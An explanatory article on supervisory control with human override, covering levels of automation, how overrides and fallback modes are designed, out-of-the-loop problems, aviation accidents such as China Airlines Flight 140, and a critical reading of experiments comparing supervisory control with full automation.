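# Supervisory control with human override: how operators perform when the machine does everything but a person can take over

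## What is supervisory control with human override?

In supervisory control with human override, a machine plans, decides and acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it and take over temporarily. For example, software might control a robot arm that inspects a row of containers. It chooses the order of the visits, picks a path, moves the arm and records the readings. An operator follows the arm's progress on a screen and does not intervene while the work goes well. If the arm heads for the wrong container, the operator presses a key to halt it and decides what happens next. The software resumes control once the problem is resolved.

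Airliners on autopilot, chemical plants, drones and partly self-driving cars all work more or less like this, and so do some of the software agents that now carry out computer tasks while a person watches. The arrangement is attractive because it combines the machine's speed and consistency with a person's judgment in cases the designers did not foresee. It takes experiments to find out whether people can still supply that judgment after an hour of watching a machine do well without them. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people perform with equipment, have worked on this question since the 1970s.

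### The supervisor's job

Thomas Sheridan, a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, contributed most to the idea of supervisory control. In *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, Sheridan and Hennessy (1984) explained the name by analogy with managing people. A supervisor gives general directions, and the staff turn them into detailed actions and later summarize the results. In supervisory control, a computer takes the place of the staff.

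In Sheridan and Hennessy's strict definition, a person sets the starting conditions for a computer, adjusts it now and then, and receives information from it, while the computer itself "closes a control loop". It reads its sensors, acts through motors or valves, then reads the sensors again and corrects itself without waiting for the person. They also allowed a looser sense, in which the computer only processes data for a display or turns a command into detailed movements, without immediate feedback. The strict sense matters more here because a person may need to interrupt a machine that keeps acting on new information without a person's approval. Their simplest example of an interruption is a lift operator who sees a passenger coming and presses the "door open" button. The button reverses the automatic closing, and the machine needs no more intelligence than a few relays can provide.

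Sheridan divided the supervisor's work into five roles. Olson and Wuennenberg's *Autonomy Based Human-Vehicle Interface Standards for Remotely Operated Aircraft* applies them to a person in charge of a drone.

- **Planning.** The operator decides whether to alter the heading or enter new waypoints, which display will show that the change worked, and whether the new route suits the aircraft's navigation equipment.
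- **Teaching.** The operator enters the instructions. (Sheridan and Hennessy call this step instructing.)
- **Monitoring.** The operator checks that the aircraft does what the plan called for, trims small deviations and looks for faults.
- **Intervening.** The operator breaks in because the task is complete, because the machine has requested help, or because it is doing something wrong.
- **Learning.** The operator draws lessons for the next plan.

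The roles form a cycle, but parts of it repeat at different rates. The supervisor makes small adjustments continually while monitoring, returns to instructing after an intervention, and applies lessons to planning only over long intervals.

An override is the act of stopping or replacing what the machine is doing. It does not have to involve manual control. Olson and Wuennenberg point out that Global Hawk, a large American surveillance drone, gave its operator only a limited manual mode, so an intervention on such an aircraft may consist of new instructions. How much work then falls to the person depends on the fallback mode, which is the mode the system enters after the override.

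A supervisor also differs from a monitor, though many writers treat the words as synonyms. *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) describes a monitor as someone who scans displays and waits for a critical event, such as a needle on a temperature gauge moving too far. A supervisor may also choose a plan for dealing with a failure, direct the system to a new goal, or shift manual control between person and computer from one moment to the next. The two roles differ less when something breaks, because either person then has to take direct control.

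### Four functions and ten levels

Sheridan's definition covers a lot of ground. Somebody who programs a whole sequence of movements and lets the machine run it is a supervisor, and so is somebody who only watches a machine that makes its own plans. An experimenter who wants to know which arrangement works better needs a finer division. Mica Endsley and David Kaber supplied one, which they tested on 30 people in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999). They split any control task into four functions:

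- **Monitoring** is scanning the displays to perceive the state of the system. For the robot arm, this means knowing where the arm is and which containers it has checked.
- **Generating** is formulating options or strategies for reaching the goal, such as several possible orders of inspection.
- **Selecting** is deciding on one of those options.
- **Implementing** is carrying out the chosen option, in this case moving the arm.

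A designer can give each of the four functions to the human, the computer or both, which makes 81 possible combinations. Endsley and Kaber picked ten and numbered them from manual control to full automation. Each is a level of automation, a fixed division of the four functions. They had in mind piloting, air traffic control, advanced manufacturing and remote manipulation, jobs in which an operator must divide attention among several tasks and has little time.

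| Level | Monitoring | Generating | Selecting | Implementing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Manual control | Human | Human | Human | Human |
| 2. Action support | Both | Human | Human | Both |
| 3. Batch processing | Both | Human | Human | Computer |
| 4. Shared control | Both | Both | Human | Both |
| 5. Decision support | Both | Both | Human | Computer |
| 6. Blended decision making | Both | Both | Both | Computer |
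| 7. Rigid system | Both | Computer | Human | Computer |
| 8. Automated decision making | Both | Both | Computer | Computer |
| 9. Supervisory control | Both | Computer | Computer | Computer |
| 10. Full automation | Computer | Computer | Computer | Computer |

The numbers rank the levels only roughly, and the steps between them are not necessarily equal. In a rigid system (level 7), the computer alone generates the options and the person must choose one. At level 8, the person can add options but the computer chooses, so it is unclear which level gives the person more say.

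Levels 9 and 10 differ in only one of the table's four columns, monitoring, which the human shares at level 9 and has no part in at level 10. At both levels, the computer generates the options, selects one and implements it. The table has no column for intervention, but the operator who shares the monitoring at level 9 can also intervene, and the operator at level 10 cannot.

Until someone presses the key, a level 9 machine does exactly what the same machine would do at level 10, so researchers can attribute any difference in results to the interventions, whether they rescued a bad plan or spoiled a good one. The row for level 9 doesn't describe what happens after the key press, because the system has then moved to another row. Often this is level 5, decision support, where person and machine both propose plans, the person chooses one, and the machine carries it out.

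The name of level 9 can mislead readers who know Sheridan's work, in which the supervisor plans and teaches. At level 9 the computer does the planning, so any planning or teaching by the person happens before the run begins. During the run, the person mostly monitors and occasionally intervenes. Experiments on human override examine this narrower job.

There are many other ways to divide automation into levels, and *A literature review on the levels of automation during the years* (Vagia, Transeth and Fjerdingen, 2016) reviews the competing schemes. Endsley, in *Situation awareness and the future of automation*, later used only five levels (manual, implementation aiding, decision aiding, supervisory control and full autonomy) and let a task's level change over time. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, doubt that such frameworks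 give designers of highly automated systems much useful guidance.

### The older scale, and the veto

Endsley and Kaber were revising a scale that engineers had already used for two decades. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, were concerned with underwater vehicles that a person operates from a distance, and with how much of the work a computer might take over. Their scale also has ten steps. Dekker and Woods, in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, a 1999 study of air traffic control, give a version of it that runs roughly as follows:

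1. The machine gives no help, and the person does everything.
2. The machine lists all the possible actions.
3. It cuts the list to a few.
4. It recommends one.
5. It carries out its recommendation if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, and always reports afterwards.
8. It acts, and reports only on request.
9. It acts, and reports only if it is set to judge a report worthwhile.
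10. It decides and acts without regard to the person.

The older scale follows a single decision and varies who has the authority to make it and what the person is told about it. It does not separate generating options from choosing among them the way Endsley and Kaber do, and it has no step for a person who shares the monitoring, so their level 9 has no exact counterpart on it. Step 6 comes close, but there the person can object only before the action begins, whereas an operator with an override key can interrupt while the arm is moving. Steps 7 to 9 differ only in what the person is told afterwards, and their wording does not specify whether the person can interrupt the action.

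Step 6 is the clearest example of management by exception, in which the machine acts unless a person vetoes the action in time. Dekker and Woods trace the idea to writers on factory management, including Frederick Taylor. In 1911, Taylor advised that managers should see only condensed reports in which an assistant had already marked the especially good and bad departures from past averages. In the mid-1970s, engineers applied the idea to automated systems, using a computer instead of an assistant to pick out the exceptions.

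Aviation researchers, including Olson and Wuennenberg, use Charles Billings's distinction between management by exception and management by consent. Under management by exception, the automation can perform every required action and will do so unless the operator intervenes or reprograms it. Under management by consent, it does nothing until the operator agrees. To avoid a collision, a drone under management by consent requests permission before it swerves, while one under management by exception swerves without asking, and the operator may cancel the manoeuvre if it looks wrong. Olson and Wuennenberg warn that removing the request may make the operator's job harder, because the operator must recognise what the aircraft is doing, and why, before objecting.

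Billings's wording is broad enough to include the override key, since pressing it is a way of intervening, but it is still useful to distinguish a veto from an override. A person with a veto only has to refuse, and the machine stays in control and can produce another plan. A person who overrides must choose the next action and, in some fallback modes, carry it out by hand. If the intervention was unnecessary, a veto probably causes only a short delay, while an override puts someone in charge who may have been paying only partial attention.

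Neither scale contains a rule for when to step in. Dekker and Woods criticize the older one for this and offer a distinction that helps fill the gap. An anomaly is a departure of the process itself from what people expect. An exception is a judgment that whoever is in charge is handling the situation badly, or soon will be. An obstacle in the robot arm's path is an anomaly, but if the software is already steering around it, there is no exception and no reason to press the key. The operator therefore has to understand both the state of the containers and the arm, and how the software is dealing with them.

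### Out of the loop, and how to measure it

People who watch a system tend to respond to its failures later and less well than people who have been controlling it, which researchers call the out-of-the-loop problem. Kaber and Endsley write that the watcher is slower to notice the failure, may not know which correction is needed, and may have lost the manual skill to make it. In one of their cases, an engine on a Boeing 747 over the Pacific gradually lost power. The autopilot compensated, and the crew did not understand what was happening until the autopilot could no longer do so and the aircraft fell thousands of feet. Another case is the 1987 Northwest Airlines crash at Detroit, which killed all but one of the people aboard. The crew had not set the flaps and slats for take-off and relied on an automatic warning that never sounded.

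The 747 crew lacked situation awareness, which means perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means and predicting what comes next. The usual laboratory test for it is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT. The experimenter freezes the simulation at an unpredictable moment and blanks the screens, and the operator answers questions from memory. With the robot arm, a perception question might be which container the arm is at, a comprehension question whether it is behind schedule, and a projection question which container it will reach next. The experimenter marks each answer right or wrong by checking it against the state of the simulation at the freeze, and usually reports the share of correct answers for each kind of question. Kaber and Endsley froze each of their awareness trials three times, at random points, and simulated automation failures in separate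 trials so that the questions did not interrupt anyone's recovery from a failure.

SAGAT usefully tests what operators know rather than how well informed they feel, but it relies on their memory. An operator who hasn't memorised a reading but knows exactly which dial to check loses marks, even though that operator might do perfectly well in a real control room.

Workload, the mental and physical demand of a task, is harder to observe from outside, so researchers mostly ask. The standard questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, which Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published in 1988. After a trial the operator rates six things from 0 to 100: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration, and how poorly the operator thinks the task went. The operator then goes through all 15 possible pairs of these six and says which of each pair contributed more to the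 workload. The number of times an item wins is its weight, *w*, and with *r* for the rating the overall score is

workload = (*w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + … + *w*₆*r*₆) / 15

A mental-demand rating of 60 with the maximum weight of 5 adds 20 points to the total. Many experimenters skip the paired comparisons and average the six ratings.

A low workload rating can mean that the automation has relieved the operator of tedious work and freed attention for more important things, or that the operator has stopped following the task. Researchers therefore collect workload ratings together with SAGAT scores and a measure of task performance. The three measures can diverge. When the computer took over selection in Endsley and Kaber's 1999 experiment, workload fell and situation awareness rose, but performance improved only slightly.

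## How does an override work, and how does control return to the machine?

Pressing an override key starts a sequence of steps, and the designer has to decide how each one works. The machine must first deal with any action it has half finished. It then enters a fallback mode and later returns to automatic control, perhaps with a plan that the operator has altered. Something other than the operator may also be able to trigger the switch to fallback mode. Two machines with the same automation can behave quite differently after the key press, so an experiment on override tests only one set of these design choices.

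### A telerobot with two routes out of automatic control

Kaber, Onal and Endsley (2000), in *Design of Automation for Telerobots*, used a simulated robot arm that tests plutonium storage containers. They also described the simulation in a short paper in Scerbo and Mouloua's conference volume *Automation Technology and Human Performance* (1998). The arm takes a container from a rack, sets it on a pedestal, unbolts the lid, and removes the packing and the inner vessel that holds the plutonium. It carries the vessel to a weighing station and then to a leak tester. It then repacks everything and returns the container to the rack.

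If the operator objects to what the arm is doing under supervisory control, the system passes through these states:

1. The operator presses a key, and the arm halts its current move.
2. The system shifts to decision support, so the operator now has the choice of plan.
3. The operator presses another key, and supervisory control resumes.

A breakdown takes the system along a different route:

1. A message box pops up with an error such as "robot stuck".
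2. The operator presses the key for the first letter of the message.
3. The system shifts to direct teleoperation, which is level 2 on Endsley and Kaber's scale and close to manual control. The operator plans the work and steers the arm with a SpaceBall, a ball-shaped hand controller.
4. Once the operator has completed one action sequence, such as picking up an object, the system returns to its earlier level without further instruction.

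The override lets the operator change the plan and leaves the movement to the computer. This makes sense when the arm is working properly but heading for the wrong place. After a failure, the operator has to control the movement as well, which is much harder. Participants had difficulty controlling the arm even after extensive training with the SpaceBall. A breakdown therefore put the operator in the most demanding mode in the experiment, possibly after a long spell of watching, while choosing to step in led to a fairly easy one.

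### Who may start the shift

By definition, the operator starts an override, but a system can also have triggers other than the override key. Researchers call automation adaptable if the human changes the division of work during operation, and adaptive if the machine does. The telerobot's override key makes it adaptable, but its response to failure resembles adaptive automation, because an error changes the level whether or not the operator wants it to.

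Kaber and Riley, in another paper in Scerbo and Mouloua's volume, list the main things an adaptive system can react to: the operator's performance, the operator's workload, critical events, and a model of how the operator and the system behave.

*Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation to Prevent Out-Of-The-Loop Phenomenon in Air Traffic Controllers* describes a simulator that adjusts its level of automation to the controller's vigilance. While vigilance is adequate, the level is high, and the simulator automatically accepts incoming aircraft and resolves predicted short-term conflicts. When vigilance falls, the simulator switches to a low level and returns both tasks to re-engage the controller.

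The low level gives more work to a controller whose attention has just lapsed, but it also includes aids that the high level lacks. The screen highlights any aircraft that the controller hasn't looked at in the time it takes the aircraft to fly 1.5 nautical miles, about 12 seconds at 450 knots. It also highlights aircraft that the system predicts will come into conflict within 60 seconds.

A much cruder trigger is inactivity. Bubb-Lewis and Scerbo, also in the 1998 volume, gave 64 students a talking computer partner for planning trips, and a hidden experimenter supplied its side of the conversation. The partner took over if a student neither spoke nor pressed a key for 30 seconds. If a task lasted more than three minutes, it stepped in every 30 seconds until the task was complete. Each time, it carried out only the next step and told the student what it was doing. The rule applied equally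 to students who were stuck and students who were quietly thinking. In the group that had no way to communicate with the partner, students with a strong desire for control enjoyed the session less than other students. Bubb-Lewis and Scerbo suggest that these students disliked having no say in when and how the computer would intervene.

Kaber and Riley described a dispute over whether the operator or the machine should decide how to divide the work between them. Operators may judge this poorly because they rely on their own perceptions and sense of professionalism. But a machine that reallocates work and accepts no human override can make the system less safe whenever it assesses the situation less accurately than the operator does. Kaber and Riley proposed a compromise in which the computer estimates workload and suggests a change, and the human makes it.

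They designed an experiment on this idea in which ten students eliminated moving targets on a radar-like screen while also watching a gauge. They measured workload by the share of gauge deviations each student noticed, since a student with less attention to spare would presumably miss more of them. *The Effects of Levels of Invocation Authority on Adaptive Automation* (Clamann, 2003) likewise treats the authority to invoke automation as a design decision separate from the choice of functions to automate.

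An adaptive trigger can't replace the override key, though, because a workload measure doesn't show whether the arm is heading for the wrong container. An operator with attention to spare may be the only one to notice that it is.

### The action under way

Stopping immediately, as the telerobot does, is reasonable in a simulation. On the real job, it might leave the arm holding a vessel of plutonium outside its packing while the operator decides what to do next. An aeroplane has to keep flying along some path while the pilot enters a new one, and a chemical reaction continues whether or not its controller is running. For machines like these, the designer has to specify a holding behaviour, such as level flight on the present heading, and the operator has to know what it is before pressing the key.

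A designer can avoid some half-finished actions by having the machine complete its current step before it hands over control, but this delays the handover. If a step takes 20 seconds and the arm is about to hit something, a handover at the end of the step comes too late. A system might therefore need two keys, one that stops the machine at once and one that stops it at the next safe point. The operator would then have to choose between them in a hurry.

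### The fallback mode, and what it meant on an airliner

Decision support is a good fallback when the machine's plan is bad, but it is little use when the software that carries out the plans is malfunctioning. Manual control works in both cases but requires more of the operator. The designer has to either guess which problem will cause most overrides or offer more than one fallback.

An attempt to apply Endsley and Kaber's levels to a real aircraft showed how much the fallback depends on the equipment. In 1999, a team from Mississippi State University and SA Technologies studied the automatic flight systems of the MD-11, a McDonnell Douglas airliner, for the report *Situation Awareness & Levels of Automation*. They learned Delta's reference manual for pilots, visited the airline's simulators and consulted experienced MD-11 pilots. Then they classified each flight control function as monitoring,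 planning, decision-making or control action. For each autoflight mode, they noted whether the pilot or the computer was in charge of each function, and matched the pattern to one of the levels.

The existing modes ranked low on the scale. Often they only helped pilots carry out control actions, so the aircraft had no level 9 mode for a pilot to override. To model one, the team had to assume that an expert system had been added to the flight management computer to generate flight plans, evaluate their safety and efficiency, and choose the best. A later report from the same project, Kaber (2000), gives the resulting scheme for an MD-11 simulator.

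| Level | Equivalent on the MD-11 simulator |
|---|---|
| 3. Batch processing | The speed, heading and altitude control modes |
| 4. Shared control | The pilot switches between programming the flight computer on a keypad unit and setting flight parameters on a control panel, and checks the current modes on an annunciator |
| 5. Decision support | The pilot programs a flight plan on the keypad unit |
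| 9. Supervisory control | The automation performs all flight control tasks, and the pilot can intervene and program a new flight plan |
| 10. Full automation | The automation has complete control of the aircraft |

A pilot overrides the automation on this simulator at level 9 by entering a new flight plan. This is also the pilot's job at level 5, so the fallback is effectively decision support. Typing a plan works for a route change over the ocean, but less well a few minutes from the runway.

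Kaber planned to test pilots in that situation. Private pilots would fly a re-creation of American Airlines Flight 965, which crashed near Cali, Colombia, in 1995. A runway change would force them to revise the approach shortly before landing, and the experimenters would record programming errors and see how well the pilots recovered from a wrong flight path. The team wanted a different scenario for later tests on airline pilots, who would already know about the accident and its causes.

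### When the shift ends

On the telerobot, the override ends when the operator presses a key, and the failure mode ends when an action sequence is complete. A designer can also use a timer to return control to the machine.

If the operator decides when to return control, the machine can't resume control while somebody is still working on the problem. But the operator may hand control back too soon, out of impatience or to attend to another task, or may forget to hand it back at all. The consequences of forgetting depend on the fallback mode. In decision support, the arm soon sits idle until somebody chooses a plan, which is fairly hard to overlook. In a manual mode, the operator may turn to something else, believing the automation is in control, and leave nobody controlling the vehicle.

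When an event ends the shift to manual control, the operator doesn't have to remember to hand control back. The event also provides some evidence that things are in order, though the evidence can be weak. Picking up an object with the telerobot shows that the arm can move under human guidance, but whatever stopped the software may still be there. This did no harm in the experiment because the failures were simulated. On a real machine, the same rule could return control too early, and a second failure might follow within seconds. The event may also never happen, because an operator who can't manage the SpaceBall can't complete the sequence, and so remains in the manual control that is causing the difficulty.

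Control can switch repeatedly when a measurement triggers the change. Suppose an adaptive system gives work to the operator when a vigilance score falls below 50 and takes it back when the score rises above 50. If the score wavers between 48 and 52, the work will move back and forth, and the operator may spend more effort on the changes than on the task. Engineers usually prevent this by using two separate thresholds, such as lowering the automation level below 45 and restoring it only above 60, or by setting a minimum time in each mode.

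A timed shift is predictable, and nobody can forget to end it, but it ends regardless of what the operator is doing. Kaber and Endsley summarise a target-elimination experiment that used timed shifts. Boxes of different sizes and colours moved at various speeds towards the centre of a screen, and participants earned rewards for eliminating them before they got there. In the trials with simulated failures, participants received manual control three times in each ten-minute run, at random intervals and for exactly one minute each time. They got no credit for a partly eliminated target, so a change of control partway through one could waste their effort unless the computer carried on with the same box.

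The experimenters imposed those minutes of manual control as failures, and participants did not choose them. In Endsley and Kaber's scheme, a person who intervenes at level 9 moves the system to decision support, but Kaber and Endsley's summary does not describe how participants triggered that move or whether decision support then lasted for a set time. The one-minute figure therefore can't be taken as the length of an override.

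Kaber's 1996 dissertation, *The effect of level of automation and adaptive automation on performance*, used a schedule to determine how much control the person had, whether or not anything had gone wrong. It combined manual control with each of five levels of automation, including supervisory control, and varied the automated share of the task from none through 20, 40 and 60 per cent to all of it. This design may keep a person in practice, but it isn't a way to correct a bad plan, because the manual period may begin long after the mistake.

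Designers can combine these ways of ending an override. One sensible combination leaves the operator to return control and uses a timer only as a reminder, so an operator who forgets that manual mode is on gets a prompt instead of a sudden change of control. Another requires both an event and a key press, which guards against an early return but brings back the risk that the operator will forget.

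### The plan the person changed

Suppose the robot arm still has to test containers 4, 5 and 6, in that order. The operator notices that container 6 looks damaged, overrides, and moves it to the front of the queue. The arm tests container 6, and the operator presses the key that restores supervisory control.

The arm's next action depends on a rule that the operator may never have seen. If the software resumes its old list where it stopped, it will test 4 and 5 and then test 6 again. If it makes a new plan from the current state of the containers, it will skip 6, provided that it has a record of the test. Replanning can cause a worse problem if the operator returns control before the arm has reached container 6, because the software may put 4 back at the front for the same reasons as before. Level 9 allows this, since the computer generates and selects the options. The operator then has to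 override again, and the two can keep undoing each other's choices indefinitely.

To prevent this, the software can treat the operator's choice as a constraint that stays in force until the arm has carried it out or the operator cancels it. But a constraint can remain in force after it is no longer useful, and operators make mistakes. The expert system that Mississippi State University and SA Technologies imagined for the MD-11 would have evaluated the safety and efficiency of pilots' own flight plans as well as those it generated. Such a check would let the machine warn the pilot about a dangerous change before adopting it. The designer would then have to decide whether the pilot can overrule the warning, and the case for having an override suggests that the pilot usually should be able to.

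OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) describes a software agent that carries out tasks on websites and lets the user interrupt it, stop it or take over its browser at any point. The agent can also ask the user for more details, or for permission before a consequential action. Users can interrupt to change their instructions or even the whole task, and the agent is meant to continue from where it stopped, using the new information and keeping its earlier progress.

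Unusually, the system does not collect what the user types in takeover mode, which keeps passwords private. This gap in the record is justified, but it complicates the return of control to the agent. If the user has logged in and also changed a delivery address, the agent presumably has to work out the change from the page it finds afterwards. Similarly, a factory robot that did not record its operator's movements during manual control would have to inspect the containers again before it could safely continue.

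### When the operator is wrong about the mode

Each fallback mode adds to the states an operator has to track. Mode confusion occurs when a person acts as if the system were in one mode while it is in another, so an action can have an effect the person did not intend. On Kaber's MD-11 simulator, pilots see the same set of displays under batch processing, decision support, supervisory control and full automation. They therefore cannot tell the level of automation from the screen layout and have to rely on the mode annunciator or on what the aircraft does.

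China Airlines Flight 140 crashed at Nagoya, Japan, on 26 April 1994 after an override failed because of confusion over a mode. The first officer was flying the Airbus A300 by hand towards the runway and accidentally triggered the go-around lever, which puts the aircraft into a mode for abandoning the landing and climbing away. The captain noticed and told the first officer to disengage the mode, but it stayed on. The crew then engaged the autopilot, which began to raise the nose for a climb.

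The first officer pushed the control column forward to continue the descent. A firm push disconnects the autopilot on many aircraft, but it did not on this one in go-around mode. The column moved the elevators to bring the nose down, while the autopilot moved the much larger horizontal stabiliser to bring it up, and the two roughly cancelled out for a while. By the time the crew disconnected the autopilot, the stabiliser was close to its nose-up limit. The captain took over and tried to abandon the landing, but the aircraft pitched up steeply, stalled and crashed, killing 264 of the 271 people on board.

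Japan's accident investigators found that the two pilots had not sufficiently understood the change of mode or how to override the autopilot. The crew believed that pushing the column gave them control, but they were pushing against an autopilot that was still carrying out a go-around. Airbus had already issued a modification that would make the autopilot disconnect under a strong push in go-around mode, but the airline had not yet fitted it to this aircraft.

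## Does an override improve performance compared with full automation?

An override doesn't guarantee better performance, because the operator may not notice a mistake in time or may replace a good plan with a worse one. Two experiments from the 1990s directly compared supervisory control (level 9) with full automation (level 10). In the first, a fast target game, the researchers reported no clear difference. In the second, which used the robot arm, people with an override recovered from breakdowns faster and had fewer collisions, and the work took no longer. This result favours the override, but it comes from ten students and is only just statistically significant.

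### The target game

Endsley and Kaber's 1999 experiment used a game in which players try to eliminate boxes before they reach the centre of a screen. They adapted it from an earlier task by Tulga and Sheridan. Players receive a penalty for each box that reaches the centre. There are always more boxes than anyone can eliminate, so players have to decide which ones to give up on.

Thirty students each played four ten-minute trials, two with simulated automation failures and two with pauses for SAGAT questions. That makes 60 trials of each kind, or six per level if the trials were split equally among the ten levels. The software switched to manual control three times in each failure trial, so the recovery results for any one level come from about 18 one-minute periods of manual control.

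Players processed the most boxes at levels 2 and 3, where the human plans and the computer helps carry out the plan. They processed fewer at levels 4, 5, 6 and 8, where human and computer both propose strategies. Kaber and Endsley suggest that generating options overloaded the players. But players at levels 2 and 3 generated all the options themselves and did best, so the problem may have been weighing the computer's options against their own. Whether the human or the computer chose among the options made no significant difference. Level 9, for instance, did not differ significantly from level 7, where the person must pick from the computer's list.

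The levels rank differently when compared by how many boxes players missed. Players missed the most under manual control and generally missed fewer as automation increased, but they missed the fewest at levels 7 and 8, rather than at 9 and 10. At level 7 the person still makes the choice, and at level 8 the person can still add options. This is some evidence that it helps to have a person contribute to the plan. But those players could contribute to every decision, whereas a person with an override contributes only by stepping in.

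After a failure, players recovered better if their level had required them to help carry out the actions. They did worse after levels 3 and 8, where they could queue boxes for the computer to process later. Kaber and Endsley think these players were concentrating on future boxes and didn't notice that the computer had stopped. Batch processing (level 3) was among the best levels while the automation worked and among the worst when it failed. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, Endsley and Kaber conclude more generally that automated implementation helps people most in normal operation but harms their recovery from failures. The summary does not identify level 9 as better or worse than level 10 for recovery.

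Scores on the SAGAT questions differed significantly only for comprehension, meaning players' understanding of which boxes had priority and how far along the work was. Players scored higher on these questions at levels 6, 8, 9 and 10 than at the others. The computer shares the choice of option at level 6 and makes it alone at the other three. Players therefore had better comprehension at level 9 than at level 7, although they did equally well on boxes processed at both, and level 9 was in the same high-scoring group as level 10.

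Levels 9 and 10 may have produced similar results because players seldom intervened, which would make both levels, in effect, full automation. Kaber and Endsley's summary gives no count of interventions, but the game gave players little reason to step in, since the boxes kept moving and a partly eliminated box earned nothing.

### The robot arm

Kaber, Onal and Endsley tested five of the levels on the simulated robot that inspects plutonium containers. They published the results in their 2000 article and, more briefly, in a conference paper in Scerbo and Mouloua's volume. Ten Texas Tech University students, six men and four women, worked at every level, so the researchers could compare each person's results across levels.

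The participants spent the first day on action support (level 2), learning to steer the arm with the SpaceBall. Over the next four days they trained and took tests under batch processing, decision support, supervisory control and full automation. Each of these four tests included two breakdowns, as well as three pauses for participants to answer SAGAT questions and rate their workload.

In the table below, *F* measures the differences between levels relative to the ordinary variation in the data, and *p* is the probability of an *F* at least that large if the level made no difference. Both cover all the levels together. The last column shows the result of Tukey's test, which compares the levels in pairs.

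| Measure | Printed result across levels | Supervisory control against full automation |
|---|---|---|
| Time to finish a container | *F*(4, 9) = 53.85, *p* < 0.001 | No significant difference |
| Time to recover from a breakdown | *F*(3, 9) = 3.11, *p* < 0.05 | Supervisory control faster |
| Awareness: projection questions | *F*(4, 9) = 3.4, *p* < 0.05 | No significant difference |
| Workload (NASA-TLX) | *F*(4, 9) = 22.538, *p* < 0.001 | No significant difference |

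Participants intervened often under supervisory control, yet they finished containers about as fast as the arm did under full automation. The completion times excluded only periods of manual control after breakdowns, so they included any delay from the interventions. Ten people are too few to rule out a small delay, but there was no sign of a large one. Both modes were significantly faster than batch processing, in which participants could queue several moves but usually waited to make sure each one finished safely before ordering the next.

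The 2000 article contradicts itself about the speed of action support, the nearly manual level, but the conference paper settles the point by reporting that it was slower than every other level. Kaber, Onal and Endsley partly blame the SpaceBall, which was hard to use. Lack of practice may also have contributed, because action support always came on the first day.

Workload fell as automation increased. Action support and batch processing each differed significantly from all the other levels, but decision support, supervisory control and full automation did not differ significantly from one another. Being able to intervene therefore did not make the job noticeably more demanding than just watching, which is a little surprising because participants intervened often and had to choose a plan each time.

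The 2000 article also reports fewer collisions under supervisory control than under full automation. The software was the same in both modes, so operators probably prevented collisions by stopping the arm when they saw it heading for something.

The faster recovery is harder to explain, because the override key played no part in it. After a breakdown, participants in both modes had to steer the arm by hand in the same way. Unless the difference was due to chance, something before the breakdown must have caused it.

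### Did intervening keep operators informed?

Kaber, Onal and Endsley suggest that intervening often made their participants more aware of what the system was doing, and so better prepared for a breakdown. This is plausible, since an operator who has just changed the order of the containers probably knows where the arm is going next.

The experiment's SAGAT scores don't support the idea that interventions kept operators informed, because they were not significantly higher under supervisory control than under full automation. Perception and comprehension scores did not differ significantly between levels of automation. Projection scores did, but the only significant pairwise difference was that action support scored higher than batch processing.

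This does not disprove the explanation. With only 30 sets of answers per level, three from each participant, the study could easily have missed a modest difference. An intervention might also sharpen awareness for only half a minute, which would help with a breakdown soon afterwards but barely change an average over pauses that came at random moments. Still, the only direct measurement of awareness gives no reason to prefer this explanation to others.

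The researchers' reasoning is also less convincing when they include decision support. They argue that operators recovered faster under supervisory control than under full automation because they were more involved, but faster than under decision support because they were less involved and had more time to watch the arm instead of evaluating plans. They then attribute the good recoveries under batch processing to greater involvement. There may be an ideal amount of involvement, but this account could fit almost any ranking of the four levels. Tukey's test also found only two significant differences in recovery time, between full automation and batch processing and between full automation and supervisory control, so the difference between supervisory control and decision support that the researchers explain may not exist.

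Readiness is a more likely cause of the faster recovery than manual practice. People who expect to press a key at any moment probably keep a hand near the keyboard and watch the screen, so they may respond sooner to an error message even if they would answer questions about the arm no better than anyone else. Manual practice is an unlikely cause because the computer still moved the arm after an override, so intervening gave operators no extra practice with the SpaceBall.

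Records of the interventions could help separate these explanations. If intervening informs people, participants who had intervened just before a breakdown should have recovered faster than those who had last intervened long before it. If the benefit comes from readiness, the time since the last intervention should matter little, and even someone who had an override but never used it should recover quickly. An experimenter could also show a second group the same interventions without giving them a key, so that they would see everything the first group saw but have no reason to be ready to act.

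### How firm is the recovery result?

The numbers in brackets after *F* are degrees of freedom, and those printed for the robot experiment do not fit its design. The second number reflects how much data the test had for estimating ordinary variation. If each of ten people contributes one average at each of five levels, it should be (5 − 1) × (10 − 1) = 36. Recovery involved only four levels, because a breakdown under action support would have left the participant at the same level. By the same calculation, the second number for recovery should be 3 × 9 = 27. Kaber, Onal and Endsley print 9 every time, which is the number of participants minus one.

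The error makes no practical difference to the results for speed and workload, where *F* is very large. It does matter for the other two:

| Measure | *p* with 9 degrees of freedom, as printed | *p* with the degrees of freedom that fit the design |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery time | about 0.08 | about 0.04 (with 27) |
| Projection questions | about 0.06 | about 0.02 (with 36) |

The researchers report *p* values below 0.05 for both, which fits the last column but not the middle one, so they probably ran the right test and printed the wrong number. Even so, the recovery result only just passes the usual threshold. With two breakdowns per person, it is based on about 20 recoveries at each level. Breakdowns occurred at random times, and some action sequences are presumably harder to complete by hand than others, so a few badly timed breakdowns under full automation could have produced much of the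 difference. The conference paper gives no average recovery times, so a reader cannot tell whether the override saved seconds or minutes.

Practice might also have affected the comparison. The conference paper lists full automation last among the levels that participants worked through from the second day onwards, but it does not specify whether everyone followed that order. If they did, they had the most SpaceBall practice when they reached full automation, which should have helped them recover faster there and so worked against the result that the researchers found. Boredom by the fifth day could have had the opposite effect.

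The robot tests combined failures and SAGAT pauses for questions in the same trials, whereas the target game kept them separate. Operators who expect questions about the arm have a reason to watch it closely, even if they can't intervene. The pauses may therefore also have kept the full-automation operators more alert than they would be in an ordinary job. If so, the experiment understates the advantage of an override.

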